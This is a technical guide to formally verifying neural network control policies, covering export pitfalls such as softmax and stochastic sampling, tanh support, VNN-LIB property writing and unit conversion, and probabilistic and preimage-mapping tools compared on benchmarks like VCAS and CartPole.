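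When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the exported file returns the position of the chosen action. A verifier generally needs the scores behind that choice, so the user cuts the file just before the choice is made. Many networks also turn the scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Softmax preserves their order, so removing it does not change which action has the highest score. Both cuts are exact except where two scores tie, and the query can count a tie as a violation to be safe.

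### Policies that sample their actions

Removing the softmax is harmless only if the deployed policy always takes the highest-scoring action. A policy that samples its actions can still take another action in states where a verifier has proved that the safe one scores higher. For example, if there are two actions and their logits differ by 4, the policy takes the lower-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about once in 56 decisions. Over 100 such decisions, it has an 84% chance of doing so at least once.

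The script in Stable Baselines3's export guide sets `deterministic=True`, which selects the most probable action, but the library's `predict` function samples an action by default. A team that follows the guide for verification and keeps the default in deployment will accidentally verify one policy and run another. According to the guide, the script can also export the stochastic policy, but the output then depends on a random draw as well as the observation, so a standard query has no fixed function f to check.

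The simplest remedy is to turn off sampling in deployment, so that the proof applies to the deployed policy. This changes the policy, so the team should measure its return again.

If the policy has to sample, the requirement can limit the unsafe action's probability instead. With two actions, limiting this probability to at most 0.001 is equivalent to requiring the unsafe action's logit to be at least ln 999, or about 6.9, below the other. Any step-wise verifier can check this linear condition. With more than two actions, the exact condition contains a sum of exponentials, but a lead of ln 999 by any one other action is sufficient, because further actions can only reduce the unsafe action's share. This simpler condition is sound but slightly too strict. For example, an unsafe action that trails three others by 6 each has a probability of about 0.0008, which meets the limit even though no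 lead reaches ln 999.

Continuous policies often draw the action from a normal distribution. The action is m + sε, where m is the network's output, s is the spread, and ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The user can make ε an additional input to the network and let it range from −3 to 3. If s is a fixed number, this adds only a linear term. A proof over this range covers 99.7% of draws for a single action, but over 100 steps there is a 24% chance that at least one draw falls outside it. Widening the range to ±5 reduces the chance per draw to less than one in a million, but the property becomes harder to prove and may stop being true.

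SAC samples an action first and then squashes it. *Source code for stable_baselines.sac.policies*, from the library's predecessor, Stable Baselines, computes the deterministic action as the tanh of the mean and the random action as the tanh of a sample. Sampled torques therefore stay within the motor's range but can take almost any value in it.

Exploration code can also undermine a proof. During training, a deep Q-network's actions are often chosen uniformly at random in a small fraction of decisions. If the deployed code still does this in 5% of decisions and there are four actions, even the worst action has at least a 1.25% chance of being chosen in every state, whatever the network computes.

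### Why tanh and sigmoid are harder than ReLU

The default PPO network in Stable Baselines3 has two hidden layers of 64 units with tanh activations. Marzari and colleagues give a Yes for RL readiness to nnenum, a verifier designed for ReLU networks. Their table lists the architectures each tool takes, such as fully connected or convolutional networks, but not the activation functions. Someone who trained a policy with the library's default settings could choose nnenum from the table and be unable to use it.

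Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but tanh is curved everywhere. A verifier can enclose it between two straight lines and narrow the gap between them by splitting, but can never close it. Between 0 and 1, for example, tanh lies above the line joining its endpoints and below its tangent at 0.5, and these lines are up to 0.094 apart. Splitting the interval in half and redrawing the lines reduces the largest gap to 0.024, and each further halving shrinks it by a factor of about four. The bounds will eventually be tight enough to prove a property that holds with some margin, but the splitting may go on forever if the output just touches the limit.

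*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as complete for ReLU-based networks, although the tool also accepts sigmoid and softmax.

For ReLU networks, there is a procedure that always ends with the right answer, though it may be slow. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that networks with smooth activations built from the exponential function, such as sigmoid and tanh, have such a procedure only if one exists for a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski's problem is to decide whether statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function are true, and it was open when the paper was written. This matters less in practice, because a tool that proves properties with a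 little slack is enough for most engineering purposes.

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. All eight accepted ReLU networks, and four (Marabou, VeriNet, αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB) accepted sigmoid networks. Of those four, all but Marabou also accepted tanh networks.

A verifier may also accept a network and still fail to answer queries about it. VeriNet settled 556 of 600 queries on tanh networks that classify handwritten digits, but none of 600 on tanh networks for small colour photographs. The two tools that run on graphics processors settled 497 of those 600, with 494 counterexamples and only three proofs. For the same photographs, these tools produced 102 proofs in 2,500 queries on ReLU networks and 66 in 600 on sigmoid networks, so the activation function can't be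 the main reason for so few proofs. The networks also differed in size and training. Policies usually have far fewer inputs than photographs, which should help, but König did not test any policies.

A user whose tool does not support tanh can choose another tool, replace each tanh with a piecewise-linear approximation, or retrain the policy with ReLU. The approximation needs an error bound for the whole network. Retraining with ReLU requires changing only one argument in Stable Baselines3, but it produces a different policy.

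### Operator support

An ONNX file is a graph of operations, and a verifier has to support every one of them. The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition differ widely:

| Tool | Stated support or limit |
|---|---|
| Bright | Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU |
| nnenum | ReLU networks, with some support for residual connections |
| PyRAT | Several activations, including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and rounding down |
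| α,β-CROWN | General graphs, including tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and pooling |
| Agate | Most common operations, but none whose output shape depends on the input |

Agate's limit rules out, for example, dynamic slicing, in which the network computes the position or size of an array slice as it runs. Whether a policy loads can therefore depend on how the exporter wrote it as well as on what it computes. At the time of the competition, Agate also could not read strict inequalities in the property file.

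Users can often rewrite a network's graph without changing its outputs. One competition benchmark uses "two-level lattice" networks, which are naturally drawn as several parallel paths. Many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers, so the benchmark's developer stacked the paths into one equivalent chain with many weights set to zero.

An exact rewrite can still change how long verification takes. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, deliberately turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs that stay in one state throughout the input set with ReLUs that can switch. The competition used it on ACAS Xu and other networks to create harder tasks, and tripled the time limit for them. Conversely, if a verifier times out on an awkwardly exported policy, it may succeed on a cleaner graph of the same function.

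Cordeiro and colleagues describe adding support for new types of layer as tedious, repetitive and prone to error, because each type typically needs its own module in the verifier. This work is becoming easier. The verifier vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and its team entered it in every benchmark.

### How benchmark designers altered real models

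Published benchmarks show how much people change models to fit the tools. The first four rows below come from the control benchmarks described by Sasaki and colleagues, and the last two come from NN4Sys, a set of networks for computer systems.

| Model | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for a cart and a unicycle | Subtract 10 or 20 from the output, or multiply it by 11, after the network | Exact, provided the analysis includes it |
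| Spacecraft docking | Pre-processing and post-processing added to the network as linear layers | Exact |
| Spacecraft docking | Hard clipping of actions replaced with tanh for training | Different policy |
| Spacecraft docking | Only position and velocity given as inputs | Different policy |
| NN4Sys database index, 2021 | Two stages of networks merged with hand-made layers | Exact only if the layers reproduce the switch |
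| NN4Sys database index, 2026 version | Tree of networks replaced with one larger trained network | Different model |

The docking controller steers one spacecraft relative to another. Its developers trained it with a published reinforcement-learning procedure, but first changed the inputs and replaced hard clipping with tanh. The two functions are close for small commands and differ most at the clipping limit, where an input of 1 gives 1 with clipping to between −1 and 1, but 0.76 with tanh. If the developers had swapped the functions after training, the new controller would have approximated the old one with an error of at most 24% of full thrust at any given step. Because they made the change before training, the weights also came out differently, and this bound does not limit the difference between the new controller and one trained with clipping.

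In principle, the tools did not require this change, since two ReLUs per action would have represented the hard clip exactly. But the network's hidden layers use tanh, so a ReLU-only tool would have rejected the controller with or without it.

The NN4Sys benchmark has a similar problem with choosing between networks. Its learned database index predicts where a record is stored. In the original design, the software uses a first network's rough prediction to pick one of several second-stage networks, which gives the precise answer. Many verifiers do not support this switch. For *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the benchmark's designers merged the stages with hand-made layers. Switching between two networks usually makes the output jump slightly, but a network of linear layers and ReLUs is continuous. The merged network can therefore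 match the original almost everywhere, but it has to differ in a thin strip around each jump. In the version that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers instead trained one larger network to replace both stages. A proof that this network's errors are small doesn't carry over to the original two-stage index.

Keeping the switch was also possible. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the collection by Sasaki and colleagues, has nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. For a requirement on a single decision, nine queries cover every case exactly. Runs of several decisions are harder to verify. The verifier CORA does not support multiple controllers, so its developers wrote a custom algorithm for this benchmark. In the database index, the first network's output determines which second-stage network runs, so each query would have to include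 both. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in a query, which makes this easier to write than it was in 2021, but a large tree would need a great many queries.

A substitute model is often good enough for a benchmark, because the aim is to compare verifiers. A team with a policy to deploy can also verify a substitute, as long as it deploys the substitute instead of the original policy and accepts a second training run and perhaps a lower return.

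## Writing a safety requirement as an input-output property

Once a verifier can load the policy, the user must state the requirement as a set X of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a single decision, this usually takes only a few lines. Mistakes in those lines are easy to make, and they are hard to notice because the verifier does not check whether the property matches what the user meant.

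### From plain words to inequalities

Marzari and colleagues use a navigating robot as their example. Its policy receives lidar readings (distances measured with a laser) and information about the goal, and outputs scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ for going forward, left and right. The requirement is that the robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly inaccurate.

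To define the input set X, the user starts from a particular state with an obstacle ahead. Suppose the robot has three laser beams, each accurate to ±0.05 metres, which read 1.5 metres to the left, 0.4 ahead and 1.2 to the right. In X, the reading ahead ranges from 0.35 to 0.45 metres, and every other input has its own interval. Since the inputs vary independently, X is a box.

The robot does not go forward if at least one of the other actions scores higher, that is, if max(y₁, y₂) > y₀. The requirement fails when y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂, where a tie counts as a failure. For a network that takes readings in metres, two lines of the VNN-LIB file would be:

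```
(assert (and (<= 0.35 X_1) (<= X_1 0.45)))
(assert (and (>= Y_0 Y_1) (>= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

The inequalities that describe a violation are joined with "and" when the requirement forbids an action, but with "or" when it requires one. If the robot must turn left, the requirement fails when forward *or* right scores at least as high as left. A verifier looks for an input that satisfies every assertion in the file, so putting these two inequalities in separate assertions joins them with "and". The verifier then searches only for inputs where left scores lowest, and a proof shows only that no such input exists.

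"Never forward" requires y₁ − y₀ or y₂ − y₀ to be positive at each point in the box, but which one is positive can vary, because the robot may turn left in one half and right in the other. In that case, bounds on the two differences can't prove the property until the verifier splits the box. Alternatively, the user can add the larger of y₁ and y₂ to the network as an output, since max(y₁, y₂) equals y₁ + max(0, y₂ − y₁) and one ReLU computes the second term exactly.

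### Describing the failure instead of the requirement

The second line of the file describes a failure, because VNN-LIB files define counterexamples. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but its navigation example gives Y as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which is the safe condition.

If a user copies that inequality into a file, the verifier searches for an input where the robot turns. A good policy turns everywhere in X, so the verifier returns "sat" with a "counterexample" in which the robot correctly avoids the obstacle. This is confusing, but the user will probably work out what happened. An "unsat" result is worse. The verifier returns it only if no action ever outscores "forward" in X, so the user gets an apparent proof of safety for a policy that drives straight at the obstacle.

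Running the network on one input with a known answer catches this error. If the robot correctly turns on that input, the output condition in the file should be false. Networks that give the chosen action the lowest score, such as those for ACAS Xu, need the inequalities reversed. The same test catches a mistake in their direction.

A second test is to delete the output condition and run the query again. The answer should be "sat", since any input in X now satisfies the query. If it is "unsat", X is empty, perhaps because the user swapped a lower and an upper limit, and the original query would have appeared to prove any property of any policy.

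### Bounding the difference between two scores

A correct property can be easy or hard to prove depending on how the user writes it. For example, suppose a policy has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two actions, and hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The score for going forward is h₁, and the score for turning is h₁ + h₂ − 0.2. X contains all inputs with x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1, and the policy should turn for every input in X.

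Interval bounds put both hidden units between 0.3 and 0.7. The forward score therefore lies in [0.3, 0.7] and the turn score in [0.4, 1.2]. These ranges overlap, so the answer is "unknown".

Tighter bounds on each score would not help, because the exact ranges still overlap. Both hidden units are active throughout X, so the turn score is exactly 2x₁ − 0.2, which lies in [0.6, 1.0]. The forward score reaches 0.7 only at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where the turn score is 1.0, but separate ranges don't show which values occur at the same input.

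Subtracting the scores before computing bounds fixes this. The user adds a linear layer that outputs the turn score minus the forward score, and merges it with the network's last layer. The weights on h₁ then cancel (1 − 1 = 0), leaving h₂ − 0.2. This difference lies in [0.1, 0.5], so the turn score is always higher and the property holds.

Merging the layers is an exact reformulation apart from rounding error, which is tiny next to a margin of 0.1, and here it changes the result from "unknown" to proved. Splitting X would also work, but more slowly. Cutting each input's range into quarters gives 16 boxes, and separate bounds prove the property in 15 of them. In the last box the two output ranges touch at 0.55, and one more cut is enough to prove the property there.

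Some tools combine the network and the property automatically. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate turns the two into a single model before solving. With other tools, adding the layer by hand is worth trying before concluding that a policy is too hard to verify.

### Two definitions of "violated"

Marzari and colleagues present two definitions of a violation as two ways to pose the same problem. The satisfiability definition requires only one input in X whose output is in the unsafe set Y. The reachability definition requires the verifier's computed set of possible outputs, R(X), to lie entirely inside Y.

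The definitions give different results whenever a policy fails on only part of X. Suppose x₁ in the toy policy can go down to 0.2. The difference between the scores now ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, and Y contains every difference of zero or less. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, the forward score is 0.3 and the turn score is 0.2, so the policy goes forward. This is a violation under the first definition but not under the second, because most of the range lies outside Y. The range is exact in this case, so loose bounds don't cause the different results.

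The policy fails on one sixteenth of this larger box. Under the second definition, it could fail on 99% of a box and still not violate the property, so "not violated" is a much weaker claim than "safe". Proving safety still requires R(X) and Y to have no outputs in common.

### Requirements that the format could not express

Many requirements relate the output to the input. For example, a robot's commanded speed (in metres per second) might have to stay below half the distance to the obstacle (in metres). The user could divide the range of distances into slices and give each one a fixed limit, such as at most 1 metre per second for distances from 2 to 2.1 metres. Slicing is sound but slightly too strict, and it takes many queries.

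LinearizeNN, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses an exact alternative. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the goal is to show that the network stays close to a set of linear controllers, each valid in its own region. The property has the form Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u, where l and u limit the error, so the acceptable outputs change with x. To get around a reported limitation of VNN-LIB, the benchmark adds a skip connection, which carries the inputs unchanged to the end of the network, and then a linear layer that combines inputs and outputs. In the speed example, the new output would be the speed minus half the distance, and the property would be that it stays below zero.

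The ml4acopf benchmark needed a much larger addition. Its network predicts how to run a power grid, and the designers wanted to know how badly a prediction can violate the grid's physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. Calculating these violations requires squares, sines and cosines, but VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the designers put the whole calculation inside the network. This added sigmoids, quadratics and trigonometric functions to a prediction network that has only linear layers and ReLUs.

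This workaround keeps the meaning of the requirement but requires more of the verifier. A tool for ReLU networks could load the predictor but not the requirement. Two such tools, nnenum and Bright, entered LinearizeNN in 2026 but not ml4acopf. A similar problem would arise if a robot arm's policy output joint angles and the gripper had to stay above the table. The gripper's height depends on the sines of the angles, so verifying even a plain ReLU policy would require a tool that supports sines.

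Some requirements compare two decisions. For example, a designer may require that the car never brake less hard when an obstacle is closer. A violation involves two inputs, so the query needs two copies of the policy whose inputs differ only in the distance to the obstacle. The NN4Sys benchmark has properties of this kind, which require a larger output for a larger input. Under VNN-LIB 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one network first.

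### What version 2.0 changes

In Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, one of the format's developers announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It lets an assertion mix inputs, outputs and the values of hidden layers, so the speed requirement no longer needs a skip connection. After a line that gives the version, the query would be:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [1])
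  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 2.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (>= Y[0] (* 0.5 X[0])))
```

The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding. As Roy and colleagues explain, this can make a proof unsound for the deployed network, but the assumption is now explicit in the query.

A query can also declare a second network `equal-to` the first, which covers the braking requirement, or `isomorphic-to` it, which means it has the same structure but different weights. A team that has retrained a policy can use `isomorphic-to` when it wants to show that the policy's outputs have barely changed. Both declarations let a verifier reuse bounds from one network for the other, which it could not do with a merged file.

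Version 2.0 allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, but still has no trigonometric functions. The ml4acopf designers could now move the squares into the query, but would have to leave the sines and cosines in the network. Sources disagree about what version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool had its own parser, so what it allowed in practice probably depended on the tool.

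Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. One of those four covers adaptive cruise control, and two use ACAS Xu networks, one for monotonicity and one for isomorphic networks. Tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. But only six of the thirteen tools scored in the extended track, and the SobolBox entry still read only version 1.0. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

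The new standard also defines a command that makes a verifier list what it supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier, runs this command and stores the output for each release. Users can then search for tools by the operations and the kind of arithmetic they need. The database is close to a readiness rating for each combination of tool, policy and property, but it records only what a tool accepts, not whether the tool will finish.

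### Requirements in metres and networks in other units

Even a more expressive format does not close the embedding gap between real-world quantities and the network's normalised inputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2025) traces the gap to a missing step in the proof that a whole system is safe. Interactive proof assistants suit the part of the proof that shows the system is safe if its controller has some property in real-world units. Network verifiers suit the part that shows the network has some property in its own units. Neither is good at the missing step, which is to show that the network's property implies the controller's.

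The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous one y, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. A proof by induction over time steps shows that the car stays on the road if |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The proof uses a model of the car and the wind to reduce a requirement on the whole run to a requirement on a single decision.

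The network receives normalised readings, p = (x + 4)/8 and q = (y + 4)/8. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8p − 4 and y = 8q − 4 turns c + 2x − y into c + 16p − 8q − 4. The requirement therefore fails if c + 16p − 8q is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75, which gives two queries that few road engineers would recognise as their requirement.

The specification language Vehicle does this conversion automatically and produces the two queries for the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. Vehicle can also export the result to the proof assistant Agda for use in the induction proof. A stored fingerprint of the network file makes the Agda proof fail if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

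Vehicle can express only what Marabou can solve. It rejects nonlinear constraints, for example, so it would not help with the robot arm. It also can't check that the normalisation formula in the specification matches the one in the deployed code. If the car's code divides by 10 instead of 8, the proof is about a different controller. Still, an error in one readable formula is much easier to spot than an error in a list of converted limits.

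### Who chooses the input set

In the car example, the limits on the inputs follow from the requirement. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, and the sensor adds at most 0.25 metres of error, so X covers every reading the controller can receive while the car is on the road. In the navigation example, the engineer chooses a state and how far X extends around it. Marzari and colleagues describe X as typically a neighbourhood of one state, sized to cover sensor noise or errors in estimating the state.

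A proof over that box shows that small errors can't make the robot drive at this particular obstacle, 0.4 metres away, with these distances to the left and right and the goal in this direction. The requirement "Never go forward when an obstacle is ahead" covers far more situations. The obstacle could be 0.6 metres away, or the goal could be right behind it, where a policy trained to reach goals is perhaps most likely to go forward. The box also excludes the reading from a failed beam that reports its maximum range, which is more likely to cause a crash than an error of 5 centimetres.

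Boxes in published benchmarks can be very small. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether an image classifier's output changes when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In ml4acopf, the designers chose the disturbance size and the acceptable violation by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes a good test of verifiers, because the organisers would learn little from easy failures. But a team that copied such a box for its own policy would be choosing X to suit the tool.

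Covering more situations takes more boxes or larger ones. A VNN-LIB file can list several boxes, but dividing each of nine inputs into ten slices would give a billion boxes. A single large box needs only one query, but it lets each input vary independently. Neighbouring laser beams that hit the same wall give related readings, so a large box also contains combinations that no real room could produce, and a counterexample may be one of them. Adding constraints that link neighbouring readings would exclude some of these combinations, if the verifier accepts an X that is not a box.

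Covering the whole input space can be practical when there are few inputs. The cersyve benchmark, whose tasks have two to six state variables, takes the entire bounded state space as X because its networks have to satisfy their conditions in every state. For a policy with dozens of sensors, someone has to decide which situations matter. That person should know the robot and where it will work, and should record the reason for each limit's value, because the verifier's output won't indicate that a dangerous situation was left out.

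## Proofs, probabilities and maps of unsafe states

When a verifier returns "violated" for a large input set, the developer gets one bad input and little idea of how common such inputs are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this makes it impossible to rank two networks that both have a counterexample. In their toy example, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points in the input set violate the property, but an ordinary verifier would report just one.

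Some newer tools give other kinds of answers. A *probability bound* gives the share of the input set that is safe and the confidence in that figure, such as "at least 99.5% of the box is safe, with 99.9% confidence". A *preimage* method returns a map of the regions where the policy takes a given action. The map may come with a proof or only a probability bound.

Many of these tools accept a trained ReLU policy as easily as an ordinary verifier does. Marzari and colleagues rate several of them "Yes" for RL readiness, but the user still has to decide whether the weaker answer is good enough.

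### What a sample can guarantee

The sampling methods rely on a short calculation. If less than 99.5% of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is below 0.995ⁿ, which is just under 0.001 for n = 1,379. So if 1,379 random inputs all turn out safe, the user can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. In general, n must be at least ln δ / ln R, where R is the required safe share and δ is the accepted risk of error. Sampling scales well to large problems because n doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input variables.

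The other 0.5% can matter a great deal. If a failure region fills one ten-thousandth of the box, 3,500 samples will miss it about 70% of the time. When there are many inputs, a region can also be wide but fill only a small share of the box. With 22 inputs, a region that spans 78% of the range of every input fills less than 0.5% of the box.

The calculation also treats every point in the box as equally likely. This may be roughly right for sensor noise around one reading, but it is usually wrong for a box that covers many situations, because the policy's actions determine which states come next and may lead into the bad 0.5%.

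*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same calculation to map safe and unsafe regions of the input space. Its tool, ε-ProVe, samples 3,500 inputs in a box and checks the property on each. It stores the box as safe if every sample is safe, and as unsafe if every sample is unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size. The sample is larger than 1,379 because the 99.9% confidence has to cover all the boxes at once, which takes about 3,250 samples per box for up to 10,000 boxes.

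ε-ProVe was run on two robot-navigation policies with 22 inputs and five actions. For one policy, ε-ProVe took a minute to find 545 safe boxes, which filled 64.7% of the input set. Sampling a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and estimated the true share at 67.6%, but did not show where the safe inputs were. For the other policy, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to report that the whole input set was safe, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed the result.

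### Sampling inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with bound propagation. Bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two lines, which depend on the range of values that can reach it. Ordinary methods overestimate this range, and the error grows from layer to layer. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, instead runs random inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest values that occur at each neuron.

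In a small example network, the true output range is −33 to 18.89. CROWN gives bounds of −42 and 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.4 and 24.23.

The sampled ranges can be too narrow. If no sample gives a neuron a negative input, the method treats its ReLU as always active, although a rare input might switch it off. The basic guarantee therefore covers only a chosen fraction of the box, with a chosen level of confidence.

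A stronger version uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to widen each range by an amount that depends on the gaps between the most extreme samples. The widened ranges cover every input in the box with confidence 1 − 2mp, where m is the number of neurons and p is the accepted risk at each end of each range. For the same confidence, a larger network needs a smaller p, which makes the ranges wider.

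This version assumes that the sampled values have a tail of a particular shape, and the correction can be too small. When the developers applied it directly to the output of the example network, it gave a maximum of 18.83, slightly below the true 18.89. The full method gives 24.3, because the linear bounds add enough slack to cover the error.

On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified up to 3.6 times as much input noise as CROWN, at 99% confidence. Newer versions of CROWN already compute tighter ranges, so the advantage over them was smaller, at about 1.5 times in the closest case. Policies are usually smaller than these classifiers, so ordinary bounds may be tight enough for many of them.

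### Why an exact map is so hard to compute

A verifier needs to find only one bad input, and that problem is already NP-complete. An exact map also gives the number of bad inputs, since the user can add up the unsafe regions. Marzari and colleagues showed that computing this number is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof reuses the encoding of 3-SAT puzzles as networks. If each input variable can only be 0 or 1, every solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also count the puzzle's solutions. Producing the map is at least as hard as counting, so it is #P-hard.

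A rough count isn't necessarily easier to compute. Guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of two still requires distinguishing zero unsafe inputs from one, which is the original NP-complete problem. Sampling avoids this difficulty because its error is relative to the whole box, but it may report no unsafe inputs when there are a few.

*When to Trust AI* (2023) explains that exact methods start from the chosen outputs and work backwards through the network layer by layer. They divide the input set into regions on which the network is linear, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. These methods need piecewise-linear activations, so they don't work on the default tanh policies from Stable Baselines3.

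### Approximate maps that come with a proof

PREMAP computes a map that may be inexact but still comes with a proof. Suppose the user wants to know where the output of the earlier absolute-value network is at least 0.5. For inputs x between −1 and 1, the output is at least x, so every input from 0.5 to 1 belongs on the map. The output is also at least −x, which adds the inputs from −1 to −0.5, but a single linear bound can't give both regions. PREMAP therefore splits the interval, and with a split at 0 and one bound on each side, the map is exact.

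Upper bounds give the outer region, which contains the whole preimage. Before the split, the best linear upper bound is 1 everywhere, so it excludes nothing. After the split, the bounds are −x on the left and x on the right, and they exclude everything between −0.5 and 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues use random samples to decide which piece to split next and which valid bound gives the best region. An unlucky sample can slow the tool down but can't make the map wrong.

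*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes only an outer region. For a chosen direction in the input space, it finds a limit that no input with the given output can cross. Limits in several directions together enclose all such inputs. Ordinary bound propagation narrows the ranges inside the network using only the bounds on the input. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, and it goes through the layers repeatedly because each narrower range can help narrow the others.

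An enclosure of this kind has no gaps, so for the absolute-value network it would be the entire interval from −1 to 1 unless the user splits the input set first. On a control benchmark for finding the states that lead to an obstacle, INVPROP's bounds were 2,500 times tighter than an earlier method's, and it ran 2.5 times as fast. That benchmark also requires the equations of motion. The verifier α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP.

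### Four methods on the same policies

RF-ProVe uses sampling but is designed to produce a map with fewer pieces than ε-ProVe's. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs. Each tree cuts the input set into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every sample has the chosen output. If a box contains too few samples for the guarantee, RF-ProVe draws new ones and discards the box if any of them has a different output. On LunarLander, this check reduced the error from 3.5% to 0.3%.

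The survey's comparison of preimage tools comes from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, which also gives the number of regions in each map. *Coverage* is the share of the true preimage that the map includes. *Error* is the share of the map that lies outside the true preimage. For example, if the preimage fills 40% of the input set, a map with 75% coverage and no error includes 30% of the input set and misses the 10% that makes up the rest of the preimage.

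| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
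| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

VCAS is a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft by climbing or descending. Its rows are averages over those networks. The exact method took an hour and three quarters per network and could not handle policies as large as those for the other three tasks. PREMAP covered about 90% of the VCAS preimage in 13 seconds without any errors.

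The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target. PREMAP was still at 79% after eleven minutes, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems at 85%. On CartPole and LunarLander, ε-ProVe was the fastest, although its maps had more pieces.

The times are not quite comparable, because PREMAP proves that every input in its map belongs there. RF-ProVe's boxes may also overlap, which helps reduce their number. All the approximate methods estimate coverage from 10,000 samples, so a difference of one percentage point means little. The comparison also leaves out PREMAP's faster successor, PREMAP2.

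RF-ProVe's theoretical coverage guarantee does not explain these results. For CartPole, which has four inputs, meeting the theorem's conditions at the settings used would require over a billion training samples, but the experiment used 20,000. The 90% on Dubin's rejoin is therefore a measurement on one policy, and another policy of the same size could do worse. The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately, so RF-ProVe could accept a few bad boxes among thousands of candidates. The measured errors were still below the permitted 0.5% in every task.

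In the original experiment, the mapped regions are the inputs for which the policy prefers a given action, although the survey's caption calls them unsafe. For CartPole, they are states in which the pole is rotating left and the policy prefers action 0. In the standard version of the task, action 0 pushes the cart left, which is normally the correct response. The table is good evidence of how well the tools map these regions, but it does not show how often the policies fail.

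### Whether a map makes a method more ready

Marzari and colleagues argue that a map of unsafe states makes a method more RL-ready, but that depends on how the map is used. The requirements for the map are very different for retraining, for a shield that blocks unsafe actions, and for an estimate of the remaining risk.

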